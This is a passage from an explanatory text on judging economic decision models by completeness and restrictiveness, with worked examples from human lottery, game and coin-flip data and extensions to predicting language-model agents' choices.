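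Fudenberg and colleagues analyzed 23,137 choices in 486 games, using three overlapping sets of games. Set A leaves out games in which one action is worse than another whatever the opponent does. Set B contains games in which the two players' highest possible combined payoff is much larger than the highest they can get when the player chooses an action that one of the model's levels would choose. Set C contains games in which the level-1 action has a far higher average payoff than the next best action against an opponent who chooses at random.

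The model makes fewer mistakes in Set B than in Set A, but it is 68% complete in both because people's choices in Set B are also easier to predict. In Set C, it captures nearly all the variation that can be predicted from a player's payoff table, even though it is wrong in 28% of cases. Looking for a better model therefore makes little sense in Set C, though it does make sense in Sets A and B.

In the last application, online workers made up strings of eight coin flips meant to look random. They were told they would be paid only if a program could not recognise their strings as human-made. After dropping workers who repeated themselves a lot, Fudenberg and colleagues kept 21,975 strings from 471 people. The task is to predict the probability that the eighth flip is heads from the first seven. With a real coin, no rule could predict better than always answering 50%.

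People tend to think that luck evens out, so they switch too often. The Rabin and Vayanos model captures this by making each past flip reduce the chance that the next one matches it, with older flips having less effect. It lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.2492. An older model by Rabin, in which people act as if drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, has an error of 0.2494 and is 10% complete. The Rabin and Vayanos model explains only about 0.3% of the variance that perfect prediction would explain, but the lookup table explains only about 2.4%. The ratio of the two is roughly the model's reported completeness of 14%. That figure is imprecise because the standard error of the model's score (0.0007) is nearly as large as its improvement (0.0008).

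Low completeness can be a reason to look for what a model is missing. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) describe 86 games in which the cognitive hierarchy model was 76% complete and an algorithm based on decision trees predicted better. They looked at the 14 games in which only the algorithm was right. In each, another action had an average payoff almost as high as the level-1 action's, but its payoff varied less, and people preferred it. Fudenberg and Liang therefore added one parameter for risk aversion to the level-1 rule, which then predicted at least as well as the algorithm.

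### When the flexible predictor falls short of the ceiling

When there are too few repeated responses to build a table, researchers estimate the ceiling with a flexible predictor such as a neural network. If the predictor misses some regularities, its error is higher than the irreducible error, which makes the denominator too small and completeness too high.

In the language model example, the rule's accuracy is 80% and the true ceiling is 88%. If the flexible predictor reaches only 84%, the rule's completeness appears to be 0.30 / 0.34, or 88%, instead of 79%. If the predictor reaches only 80%, the rule appears to be 100% complete, although accuracy could still improve by 8 percentage points. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore treat completeness measured against a machine-learning algorithm as an upper bound.

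As a check on the lookup table, they trained bagged decision trees, which average the predictions of many trees fitted to random resamples of the data. For the lotteries, the two methods had almost equal errors (65.65 against 65.58). For the games, the trees did worse, with errors of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.29. Using the trees as the ceiling would have raised the cognitive hierarchy model's completeness from 68% to 81% in Set A, and to 103% in Set C. A completeness above 100% nearly always means the ceiling is too low.

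Lookup tables have the same problem when there are few responses per entry. Fudenberg and colleagues recomputed the coin-flip table on random subsets of the data. With 30% of the strings, the table's error was 0.2479, and the Rabin and Vayanos model would have looked 38% complete. With 10%, the table's error was 0.2592, which is worse than guessing, so the completeness formula gives a meaningless result.

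The table's error was still falling slightly as the last of the data was added. The table estimates 128 frequencies, one for each sequence of seven flips, and the noise in those estimates adds roughly 0.0016 to its error. Subtracting this amount would put the irreducible error near 0.2425 and the model's completeness near 11%. The same correction for the lotteries is about 0.4 and leaves prospect theory's completeness at 92%.

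### The forerunner: prospect theory against regression

Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017) already used machine learning as a benchmark for theories of choice in *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*. They collected 6,000 choices from more than 600 people and compared standard economic models with regularised regression.

In the part of their study about known odds, Peysakhovich and Naecker asked 315 online participants how much they would pay for gambles with two prizes and a chance of nothing (Camerer 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*). Each participant gave ten usable answers. The regressions started from five numbers, the two prizes and the three probabilities. Adding their squares and all products of two or three of these terms gave 175 variables. An ordinary regression can easily overfit with so many variables, so they used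 lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large coefficients. They fitted every model to 70% of the answers and tested it on the other 30%.

A two-parameter version of prospect theory had almost the same test error as both regressions. Fitting the parameters separately for each person roughly halved the error, and prospect theory and ridge regression were again about equal. When people did not know the odds, however, two of the most widely studied theories predicted clearly worse than machine learning.

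The losses are stronger evidence against these two theories than the tie is for prospect theory. If a flexible predictor beats a theory on held-out choices, the theory must be missing something predictable, even if the predictor is imperfect. If they tie, both may be missing the same thing. Camerer notes that the 175 variables cannot exactly reproduce the power function the theories use, so the regressions were not strictly more general. The lookup table later gave firmer support for prospect theory, though on different lotteries.

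More recent predictors don't remove the difficulty. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) compared several on the 25 lotteries over gains from the Zurich data. The study used AI systems to predict people's valuations, not to test the systems' own preferences. The benchmark was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data. A program that searches automatically for a good machine-learning model achieved 92% of TabPFN's improvement over expected value. AIDE, which uses a language model to write and select prediction scripts, achieved 74%. Prediction code written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a single reply achieved 98.8%, so it would have scored 133% if AIDE had been the benchmark. (The data are public, so the language model may have seen them in training.) It is safer to try several flexible predictors and use the one that is most accurate on separate validation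 data as the benchmark.

But all of them may fall short. The held-out error of a trained predictor is the irreducible error plus an estimation error, which can stay large when the predictor has about as many parameters as there are observations. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a minimum for the true predictable share in terms of R-squared:

best achievable R² ≥ (held-out R² + L) / (1 + L)

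L measures how strongly the fitting method reacts to noise, and a researcher can compute it from the features without the outcomes. In data on US stock-market returns, the bound put the best achievable R-squared at 20% or more, even though the held-out R-squared was negative, which would normally suggest that nothing is predictable.

Such a correction could change completeness a lot. Suppose a decision model has an R-squared of 0.09 and a flexible predictor reaches 0.10, so the model looks 90% complete. If L is 0.25, the best achievable R-squared is at least 0.28 and the model is at most 32% complete. The formula can't be applied directly to yes-or-no choices, because it assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, and an agent's choices are noisier when it is nearly indifferent.

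### What moves the figure

A completeness figure is relative to a particular set of features, and adding features can raise the ceiling but never lower it. For the coin flips, Fudenberg and colleagues also built lookup tables that used less information than the full sequence of seven flips. A table based only on the number of heads achieved 59% of the possible improvement, and one based only on the last few flips achieved 36%. A hypothetical model that uses only the number of heads and has an error of 0.2492 would be 22% complete relative to that feature but 14% complete relative to all seven flips.

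For language models, the order of the options could easily make such a difference. If order is not a feature, its effect on the agent's choices counts as irreducible error. If including it raised the ceiling in the example from 88% to 93%, the rule's completeness would fall from 79% to 70%, although its accuracy would stay the same.

Completeness also depends on the mix of problems, as the three sets of games show, and adding easy problems raises it. Suppose a researcher doubles the size of the test by adding problems in which one option is better in every respect, and both the agent and the rule always pick it. The rule's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the ceiling from 88% to 94%, and completeness from 79% to 91%, although the rule's predictions on the original problems haven't changed. Liang's survey lists several settings in which economic models are nearly complete, including average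 cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and others in which machine learning does much better, including how people play a game repeatedly. It is still an open question whether anything general distinguishes the two groups.

Completeness can depend heavily on which responses are kept. When Fudenberg and colleagues used only the first 25 strings from each worker, the Rabin and Vayanos model was 5% complete instead of 14%. The model's error barely changed (0.2491), but the lookup table's error fell to 0.2326.

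The choice of error measure can change which model comes out ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the coin-flip analysis with the share of wrong guesses in place of squared error. Rabin's older model now had the lower error, 45% against 47.5%, and its reported completeness was 19%, against 9% for the other model. The reversal is a useful warning, but the completeness percentages cannot be right because they rest on an irreducible error of 23%. With a squared error near 0.244, the true chance of heads is on average within about 8 points of 50%, so even an ideal predictor would guess wrong more than 40% of the time. With an irreducible error that high, the older model would be over 50% complete.

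The choice of naive benchmark made little difference for the lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues replaced expected value with many versions of expected utility, drawing 1,000 values for each type's risk parameter, and prospect theory's completeness never fell below 89%. The choice can matter much more for a language model that strongly favors one option. If the agent in the example takes the sure sum 70% of the time, "always predict the sure sum" is right 70% of the time. With that rule as the benchmark, the completeness of the rule being tested is 10 / 18, or 56%, instead of 79%. Researchers can avoid arguments about the right benchmark by reporting all the errors, so that readers can compute completeness with the benchmark they prefer.

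Completeness is also calculated with a model's best-fitting parameters, which nobody knows before seeing some of the agent's choices. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scored theories on the Zurich lotteries over gains using parameter values from earlier research. Expected utility kept 85% of its fitted completeness and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes below the sure sum they value as much as the gamble, kept only 3%. Its good fit came almost entirely from adjusting the parameters to the data. A separate question is how much other behaviour a model could have fitted just as well.

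## How predictable can an AI agent's choices be at best?

The ceiling on predictability is easier to estimate for a language model than for a person. A person who gets the same question twice may remember the first answer, but a language model starts each new conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless its developer has added a memory. Without such a memory, a researcher can treat the model's repeated replies as independent.

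### The agreement bound

Suppose an agent takes the gamble in 90% of its replies to a problem. The best prediction is that it will take the gamble, which is right 90% of the time. Two replies agree 82% of the time, because the agent takes the gamble in both 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and the sure sum in both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

In general, if the agent gives its more common answer with probability c, then c is the ceiling for that problem, and two independent replies agree with probability a = c² + (1 − c)². Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2c − 1)², and therefore

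c = 1/2 + (1/2)√(2a − 1)

A test contains many problems, and the researcher may have only two replies to each. Two replies say little about a single problem, but over many problems they give a good estimate of the average agreement. If a now stands for that average, the ceiling for the whole test lies within these limits:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ 1/2 + (1/2)√(2a − 1)

The lower limit holds because 1 − c is never larger than c, so c² + (1 − c)² is at most c² + c(1 − c), which equals c. The upper limit holds because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

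With an average agreement of 0.82, the ceiling can be anywhere from 82% to 90%. If the agent's choices split 90 to 10 on every problem, the ceiling is 90%. If the agent always makes the same choice on 64% of the problems and its choices split 50 to 50 on the other 36%, the average agreement is 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, and the ceiling is also 82%. A rule that predicts 80% of the choices, against 50% for guessing, would be 75% complete in the first case and 94% in the second.

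The lowest achievable squared error on a single two-way choice is c(1 − c), which equals (1 − a)/2, where a is the agreement. An average agreement of 0.82 therefore means an irreducible squared error of 0.09. With more than two options, such as eight products on a page, agreement determines only a range, and the highest achievable share of correct predictions lies between a and √a.

More replies per problem narrow the range. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the irreducible error of a two-way classification as the average probability of the less likely answer. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that using observed shares in place of these probabilities, as a researcher must, makes the ceiling on accuracy look too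 high on average. If an agent flips a fair coin and the researcher records ten replies, the more common answer makes up 62% of them on average, although the ceiling is 50%. With fifty replies the figure is still 56%. The bias shrinks much faster on problems where the agent has a clear preference, and for a 90 to 10 split it is negligible with ten replies.

A lookup table scored on held-out replies instead underestimates the ceiling, so the true ceiling lies between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

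The discussion so far concerns predicting single choices. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the irreducible error is often zero when the target is the whole distribution of answers. For example, if an agent gambles in 90% of its replies, a model can predict that rate exactly even though it can't predict each reply.

### Noise depends on the features

If both replies answer exactly the same prompt, the bound is the ceiling for a predictor that uses the whole prompt. To find the ceiling for a predictor that uses only the payoffs and probabilities, the researcher should compare replies to prompts that have the same payoffs and probabilities but vary randomly in wording and order, as they do in the test prompts. These replies will usually agree less often, which lowers the ceiling.

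The gap can be very large for a deterministic agent, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose a language model always picks the option listed first. Anyone who sees the prompt can predict its choices with certainty. But if the researcher shuffles the options and shows the predictor only the payoffs, the predictor can do no better than chance.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that an agent will give the same reply to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the software processes requests in batches and picks the order of additions according to the shape of the computation. A difference in the last digit can then decide which of two nearly tied continuations the model produces. According to *The Token Not Taken*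 (2026), a server may process one user's prompt in the same batch as other users' prompts, so the reply can depend on requests that the researcher knows nothing about. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), runs repeated exactly when other requests were kept out of the experiment and the reuse of earlier computations was switched off.

This variation probably matters most when an agent is close to indifferent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found it negligible for pieces of text with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

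Even the random draws at higher temperatures are calculated from a starting number called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users fix the seed for each request and get repeatable replies at temperatures above zero, though its deterministic mode runs about 34% slower on average. With the prompt, the seed and such software, a researcher can reproduce a reply exactly, so what the researcher calls noise is variation due to information that the chosen features leave out.

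The table shows how this affects completeness for an invented deterministic agent. The rule uses only payoffs and probabilities and is right 80% of the time in every row, compared with 50% for guessing.

| What the ideal predictor is given | Ceiling | Completeness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and probabilities | 84% | 88% |
| The same, plus the order of the options | 90% | 75% |
| The same, plus the wording | 96% | 65% |
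| The whole prompt, including irrelevant text | 100% | 60% |

Which row to report depends on the purpose. A seller who can pay for a better position on the page should count position as a feature. An economist who wants to know how an agent weighs risk may prefer to shuffle the order and treat its effect as noise. Reporting both ceilings is useful because the gap between them shows where improvement could come from. For this agent, a better formula for payoffs could add at most 4 percentage points, while information about presentation could add another 16.

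Keeping the order fixed is riskier. If the gamble is always option A, a utility function can fit the agent's habit of choosing A and appear nearly complete, then fail when the options swap places.

### Choices that follow an irrelevant identifier

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that text unrelated to a choice can determine what a model chooses. They gave six commercial language models a task in which each member of a group chooses, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's goal was to minimise (f − q)², where f is the fraction who participate and q is a target. The prompt contained an irrelevant subject line and an "agent_id", a random 32-digit hexadecimal number, but no instruction to choose at random.

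An earlier screening had suggested two rules:

- **Threshold rule:** participate if the identifier, divided by 2¹²⁸ to give a number between 0 and 1, is below q. With a target of one third, an identifier in the lowest third of the range leads to participation.
- **Residue rule:** participate if the identifier is divisible by 1/q. With a target of one third, that means divisible by 3.

To tell the rules apart, Ezaki and colleagues chose 64 identifiers for which the two rules agree and disagree equally often at q = 1/3. They tested ten settings of the six models, seven with step-by-step reasoning and three without, on every identifier at each of the targets 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They measured a rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule predicts participation minus the rate when it does not. The effect is 1 for an agent that always follows the rule and 0 for one that ignores it.

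In all seven settings with reasoning, the choices depended on the identifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's two Gemini Flash models mainly followed the threshold rule, with effects between 0.62 and 0.80. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards the residue rule (0.32), and GPT-6 Luna used both rules (0.31 for the threshold and 0.23 for the residue). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used the residue rule mainly at q = 1/3, where the effect was 0.50. In the three settings without reasoning, no effect exceeded 0.08.

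If a rule predicts participation for half of the identifiers, effects of 0.62 and 0.80 mean that it gets 81% and 90% of the choices right. The threshold rule has no parameters to fit, yet it explains most of the variation that would otherwise look like noise. In the four settings that followed the rule, two answers to the same prompt agreed in 78% to 92% of cases at q = 1/3, compared with about 50% for independent draws at the same participation rates. By the agreement bound, the highest accuracy possible for a predictor given the whole prompt is between 78% and 87% in the least consistent setting, and between 92% and 96% in the most consistent. A predictor without the identifier could do little better than guess. The ranges are rough because each agreement figure is based on about 64 pairs of answers.

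The task probably encourages this behaviour. Members of a group that cannot communicate need some way to make different choices, and an identifier is an obvious one. In a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, the payoffs already give a reason to prefer one option, so an identifier may matter much less. The rules also weakened when the target or the field name changed. At a target of 1/2, the threshold effects fell below the 0.4 minimum that Ezaki and colleagues had predicted. When they renamed the field "record_id" in a later experiment, the threshold effect dropped from 0.84 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

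Irrelevant text other than identifiers can also affect an agent's choices. In separate tests without identifiers, GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on the wording of Japanese subject lines. A researcher can check for such effects by changing one irrelevant item at a time and measuring whether choices agree less often than they do across exact repeats.

### A second copy of the agent as the predictor

Anyone with the full prompt and access to the same model can predict an agent's choices without a decision model, by running a second copy. A single reply from the copy is right with probability a, which is also the lower limit of the agreement bound. A majority vote among several replies is more accurate. If an agent chooses one option 90% of the time and the other 10%, one reply from the copy predicts 82% of its choices, a vote among three predicts 88%, and a vote among very many approaches the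 ceiling of 90%.

The copy must receive the same prompt, including the irrelevant parts. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups of four separate calls to GPT-6 Sol. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, the calls produced the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with 19% expected from independent choices. When the prompts were identical but contained no identifier, all four choices matched in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected by chance. In that condition, a copy would have predicted any single choice poorly.

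A different model may predict an agent's choices almost as well if it follows the same rule. On the 64 identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer in 91% to 95% of cases for targets from 1/5 to 1/3, compared with 53% expected from independent draws. Models that followed different rules agreed less often. The comparison was exploratory.

A copy of an agent can predict its choices accurately without providing a rule that explains them. With enough replies, the copy is close to 100% complete for any agent, whether the agent maximises expected utility or chooses by taking remainders of an identifier, so its success cannot support one account over another. It also predicts choices for only one prompt at a time. To find the price at which a shopping agent stops buying a product, someone has to run the copy at many prices, with every other detail of the page filled in. With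 a fitted rule, they can estimate that price by solving one equation, and they know in advance which choices would contradict the rule. These differences may not matter to a seller who only needs a forecast for one page. For a researcher, the copy is mainly useful as an easy source of replies for fitting a rule and estimating the ceiling.

### Can predictions be too accurate?

A good rule can predict an agent's choices better than a single reply from a copy of the agent can. Some psychologists regard the equivalent result in research on people as a warning sign. In *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, Sifar and Srivastava (2022) had 58 volunteers choose between risky and safe options taken from the contest run by Erev and colleagues. Each person answered 30 of the problems again at least a week later. The share of people who took the risk on each problem had a correlation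 of 0.85 between the two sittings. In earlier experiments, the reported correlations between leading models' predictions and people's choices were 0.92 to 0.95. Sifar and Srivastava argued that such precision is illusory and most likely reflects overfitting, because a model cannot be expected to match people's choices better than their own repeated choices do.

An agent's agreement with itself understates how well a model can predict it, because both sittings contain noise and an ideal predictor has none. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) works out the difference for average ratings. The correlation between two sets of ratings with independent noise equals the variance of the ideal predictions divided by the variance of the ratings. The correlation between the ideal predictions and either set is the square root of that ratio. If the retest correlation is 0.85, a model's predictions can therefore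 correlate with the ratings at up to √0.85, or about 0.92. For single choices, the agent in the example that splits 90 to 10 agrees with itself 82% of the time, but a predictor can be right 90% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirm this with simulations. Two simulated labellers sorted cases into two classes using the same probabilities, so they can also represent one labeller who answers twice. On F1, a measure of agreement about which cases are positive, the labellers scored 0.58 against each other, while a simple model trained on 1,000 of their noisy labels scored 0.67 against them. The model can lose this advantage if it lacks a variable that the labellers use.

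Correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 are still above the limit of 0.92, but they come from other groups of people, and the limit depends on how many answers go into each share. If the noise is independent between people, doubling their number would raise the retest correlation from 0.85 to about 0.92 and the limit from 0.92 to about 0.96. Sifar and Srivastava accept that their benchmark may vary between datasets. It may also be too high, because the same people answered both times, and any personal tastes that lasted between sittings would have raised the retest correlation.

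The stronger evidence comes from testing models across sittings. The contest's winning model had a correlation of 0.93 with the choices used to fit it. When it was fitted to one sitting and used to predict the other, the correlation was 0.84 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. The drop looks like overfitting, but the held-out test is enough to detect it without measuring self-agreement.

The simple form of the argument therefore fails for AI agents too. A rule that predicts an agent better than the agent's previous answer does may just be a good rule. A score clearly above the ceiling, however, needs an explanation. Ishida and colleagues treat such a score as a possible sign of overfitting to the test set. The ceiling estimate can also be wrong. In an example from Ushio and colleagues, an image classifier beat its estimated ceiling because the people whose answers were used for the estimate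 had seen shrunken images and were less certain. The same could happen if a researcher estimated an agent's ceiling at temperature 1 and then predicted its choices at 0.5, or if the developer changed the model in between.

A predictor can also beat the ceiling legitimately by using more features. Sifar and Srivastava say their benchmark applies only to models that use the problem descriptions, and that a model could do better by also using, for example, the order in which people saw the problems. For an AI agent, the extra feature could be an identifier.

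If an agent is deterministic, the check on exact repeats cannot detect a leak. The replies always agree, so the ceiling is 100%, and even a lookup table that contains the test problems cannot exceed it. Agreement across wordings and orders gives a lower ceiling, which a predictor with leaked information could exceed, provided it has no legitimate access to the wording or the order.

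## Could the rule have fitted any behaviour?

A decision model that is 95% complete may have captured how an agent chooses, or it may be so flexible that it would have been 95% complete for almost any agent. Testing the model on held-out choices cannot separate these cases, because with enough data a flexible model also predicts new choices of the same kind well. A lookup table, for example, gets close to 100% whatever the agent does. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to measure how well the model fits behaviour that the agent did not show.

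### Counting the patterns a rule allows

Suppose a language model chooses between the two outcomes in each pair drawn from a set of five. There are ten pairs with two possible choices each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choices. In one simple decision model, the agent ranks the outcomes without ties and always picks the higher-ranked one. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings, and each produces a different pattern, so the ranking model rules out the other 904 patterns, or 88% of the total. Every pattern it rules out contains a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

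The economists Selten and Krischker turned this kind of count into a score in 1983, and in 1991 Selten showed which assumptions lead to it. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, sets it out as a simple difference:

Predictive success = hit rate − area

The hit rate is the share of observed patterns that the theory allows, and the area is the share of all possible patterns that it allows. The score is the hit rate minus the area, so a theory that allows every possible pattern scores zero. If 18 of 20 language models choose in line with some ranking, the hit rate is 0.90, and with an area of 0.12 the score is 0.78. With only three outcomes, rankings allow six of the eight possible patterns, so the area is 0.75 and the same hit rate gives a score of 0.15.

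Liang describes two problems with this approach: it is usually hard to work out whether a formula with parameters can reproduce a given pattern exactly, and the score ignores near misses. Of the 904 patterns that no ranking reproduces, 480 differ from some ranking in only one of the ten choices, 400 differ in two, and 24 differ in three. A researcher who picks the best ranking after seeing the choices can match at least nine of the ten in 600 of the 1,024 patterns. An agent that flipped a coin for every pair would match some ranking this closely 59% of the time.

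### Measuring how badly a model fits made-up behaviour

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, propose a measure called restrictiveness that takes near misses into account. It works like this:

1. Decide which made-up behaviours to consider. These form the eligible set.
2. Draw many behaviours from this set at random.
3. Fit the model to each one as well as possible and record the remaining error.
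4. Average these errors and divide by the average error of a baseline, which is a simple rule fixed in advance.

Restrictiveness = average error of the model's best-fitting rule / average error of the baseline

A model scores 0 if it can fit every eligible behaviour and 1 if it fits them no better than the baseline does. The score cannot exceed 1 if the baseline is one of the model's rules, as expected value is for prospect theory.

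For the ranking model, let all 1,024 patterns be eligible, let the error be the number of wrong choices, and let the baseline be one ranking picked beforehand. The baseline gets five of the ten choices wrong on average, while the best-fitting ranking gets only 1.32 wrong. Restrictiveness is 1.32 / 5, or 0.26. The same calculation for smaller sets of outcomes gives lower figures:

| Outcomes | Possible patterns | Patterns a ranking allows | Share ruled out | Restrictiveness |
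|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% | 0.26 |

The share ruled out rises much faster than restrictiveness, because most of the excluded patterns are close to an allowed one. Fudenberg and colleagues show the same effect with two models that predict a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One allows only pairs whose second number is higher than the first, and the other divides the possible pairs into a checkerboard and allows only the squares of one colour. Each model allows half of all pairs, so Selten's area is the same for both. But the first has a restrictiveness of about 0.30 and the second only about 0.02, since every pair is close to an allowed square.

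### Restrictiveness and completeness together

Both measures test the same model, but completeness uses the agent's real choices and restrictiveness uses made-up ones. A model that scores high on both fits the agent well and would have fitted most other behaviour badly.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to the 25 Zurich lotteries over gains. Three-parameter prospect theory was 95% complete, and two-parameter disappointment aversion was 27% complete. For the made-up valuations, they required only that each value lie between the lottery's two prizes and always rise with a better prize or better odds (monotonicity). Restrictiveness was 0.28 for prospect theory and 0.47 for disappointment aversion. Prospect theory would have fitted most monotone valuations fairly well, so its 95% completeness is weaker evidence than it looks. Disappointment aversion rules out more, including much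 of what people actually do.

A model dominates another if it is both more complete and more restrictive. The models that no other model dominates form a frontier. In the versions of prospect theory tested on the lotteries, α curves the utility function, γ bends the probability weights, and δ raises or lowers the whole weighting curve. The version with only γ dominated the version with only α and δ. Adding δ to any version made it much more flexible but barely more complete.

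Counting parameters would not have revealed this, nor can it show how a model's flexibility depends on the problems. The same three-parameter version of prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.57 on lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on lotteries with six. Researchers testing prospect theory on a language model should therefore include lotteries with several prizes, where the theory has more chances to fail.

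Models of how people first play a game were far more restrictive. The cognitive hierarchy model had a restrictiveness of 0.992, and a level-1 model with logistic choice probabilities had one of 0.970. On real play, measured by log loss over all three actions, the cognitive hierarchy model was 44% complete and the level-1 model 73%. The level-1 model was therefore far more complete and only slightly less restrictive. Its 73% is arguably more impressive than prospect theory's 95%, because it can hardly fit made-up play at all.

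### Predictors that have no formula

Step 3 of the procedure requires a known family of rules, but nobody can list all the rules that an AI system might produce when it reads data and writes a prediction program. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure the restrictiveness of such a system's whole procedure, including its search for a formula and any mistakes it makes. The AI systems in the study predict human behaviour and are not themselves the agents being tested.

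They drew 100 made-up monotone valuation rules. For each rule, each procedure received 100 lotteries with their exact values and returned a program, which they then used to value 1,000 other lotteries. Restrictiveness was the procedure's average squared error divided by the average squared error of expected value. To measure completeness, they ran the same procedures on the Zurich data, with TabPFN's performance as the ceiling.

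Two of the procedures used the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5. In "Completion", the model wrote its program in a single reply without running code, while in "Agent" it could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before answering.

| Predictor of people's valuations | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with γ | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| Prospect theory with α and γ | 0.976 | 0.584 |
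| Completion | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Prospect theory with α and δ | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Prospect theory with α, γ and δ | 0.976 | 0.123 |
| Agent | 0.989 | 0.025 |
| TabPFN | 1 (ceiling) | 0.014 |

Completion and Agent predict people equally well, but Agent could have fitted almost any monotone behaviour. Two-parameter prospect theory is almost as complete as either and fits made-up valuations much worse, so its success is much better evidence of a real regularity in people's valuations. Adding the third parameter, δ, makes prospect theory much more flexible but no more complete.

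The programs help explain the gap between Completion and Agent. On the made-up data, 92% of Completion's programs used rank-dependent utility, the family that contains prospect theory for gains, compared with 10% of Agent's. On the human data, both procedures used this family every time. A very flexible procedure can return a fairly restrictive rule, so it makes sense to judge the rule separately from the procedure. Agent's choice of a theory over the many alternatives available to it may count slightly in the theory's favour, although the language model could have been trained on the literature or the data.

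A high restrictiveness score is harder to interpret for a procedure than for a formula, because it may just reflect poor work by the procedure. In 28 of 100 cases, Completion's program used fixed coefficients and estimated nothing from the data. Restrictiveness was 0.659 for those programs and 0.206 for the rest. When the researchers let Completion reason at length, its restrictiveness fell to 0.087 and its completeness stayed at 0.988. Telling it that it was a data scientist lowered restrictiveness to 0.183, again with almost no change in completeness. The restrictiveness of 0.328 therefore applies to one model with one prompt and one setting.

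The problem is clearer in a second application, where the task was to predict the market shares of 24 products from their prices and other attributes. Completion had a restrictiveness of 0.871, but only one of its 200 programs successfully estimated its parameters from the data. On real cereal sales, it predicted worse than the baseline.

The same application shows that restrictiveness depends on which error a researcher measures. The basic logit model, which has the same form as the one Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents, had a restrictiveness of 0.183 for market shares. A richer version, in which tastes vary between consumers, had 0.140. But when the researchers used the fitted models to predict how one product's price affects another's sales, the richer model did worse, with 0.416 against 0.267. A better fit to market shares therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions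 of what happens after a price change, so a seller who needs those predictions should check them directly.

Scores from different studies are not comparable. Three-parameter prospect theory scored 0.28 in the earlier study and 0.123 in this one, which used a continuous range of lotteries and a different method of inventing valuations. The order of the predictors was more stable. With a third method of inventing valuations, the score for two-parameter prospect theory fell from 0.584 to 0.498 but stayed well above those for Completion (0.266) and Agent (0.025).

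### Theories as compression

When one model is more complete and another more restrictive, the frontier does not rank them. Fudenberg and colleagues regard the choice between them as partly a matter of taste. Cueva argues for a single score based on minimum description length, the principle that the best theory is the one that allows the shortest complete record of the data.

The ranking example shows the idea. Without a theory, recording ten choices takes ten bits, one for each choice. With the ranking theory, it is enough to record which of the 120 rankings the agent follows, and that takes about 6.9 bits. If an agent fits no ranking, the code Cueva uses needs another ten bits. The average length per agent is then

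6.9 + 10 × (1 − hit rate) bits

The theory shortens the record only if more than 69% of agents fit a ranking, whereas Selten's score is positive above 12%. If 60% fit, Selten's score is a respectable 0.48, but the record takes 10.9 bits, which is longer than it would be without the theory.

Cueva found the same disagreement in real data. In one experiment, 96 people stated in advance how they would play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A theory of moral motivation allowed three of the eight possible plans, and 55% of the people chose one of those three. The theory's predictive success was 0.18, the best of five theories, yet using it made the record 7% longer. A version with logistic choice probabilities made the record 11% shorter, because it could give some misses a higher probability than others.

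For models that give probabilities, the description length is

−ln(highest likelihood for the observed data) + complexity

A model's complexity is the logarithm of the sum, over every possible dataset, of the highest likelihood the model can give that dataset. A model that can fit many datasets well has a large sum, so it gets a large penalty.

Cueva tested this on simulated valuations of 50 lotteries, comparing expected utility with dual theory, which bends probabilities but not utilities. Each theory had two parameters, but dual theory was more flexible, with a complexity of 5.12 against 1.88. When dual theory had generated the data, every method picked it at least 99% of the time. When expected utility had generated the data, description length picked it 99% of the time, five-fold cross-validation 68%, and AIC and BIC 48%. The wrong theory had the better held-out score in about a third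 of those simulations because expected utility's parameters were hard to estimate precisely from 50 noisy answers, which made its predictions unstable. A better held-out score therefore does not prove that a theory is correct, though someone who only wants predictions from 50 answers may still do well to use the theory with the better score.

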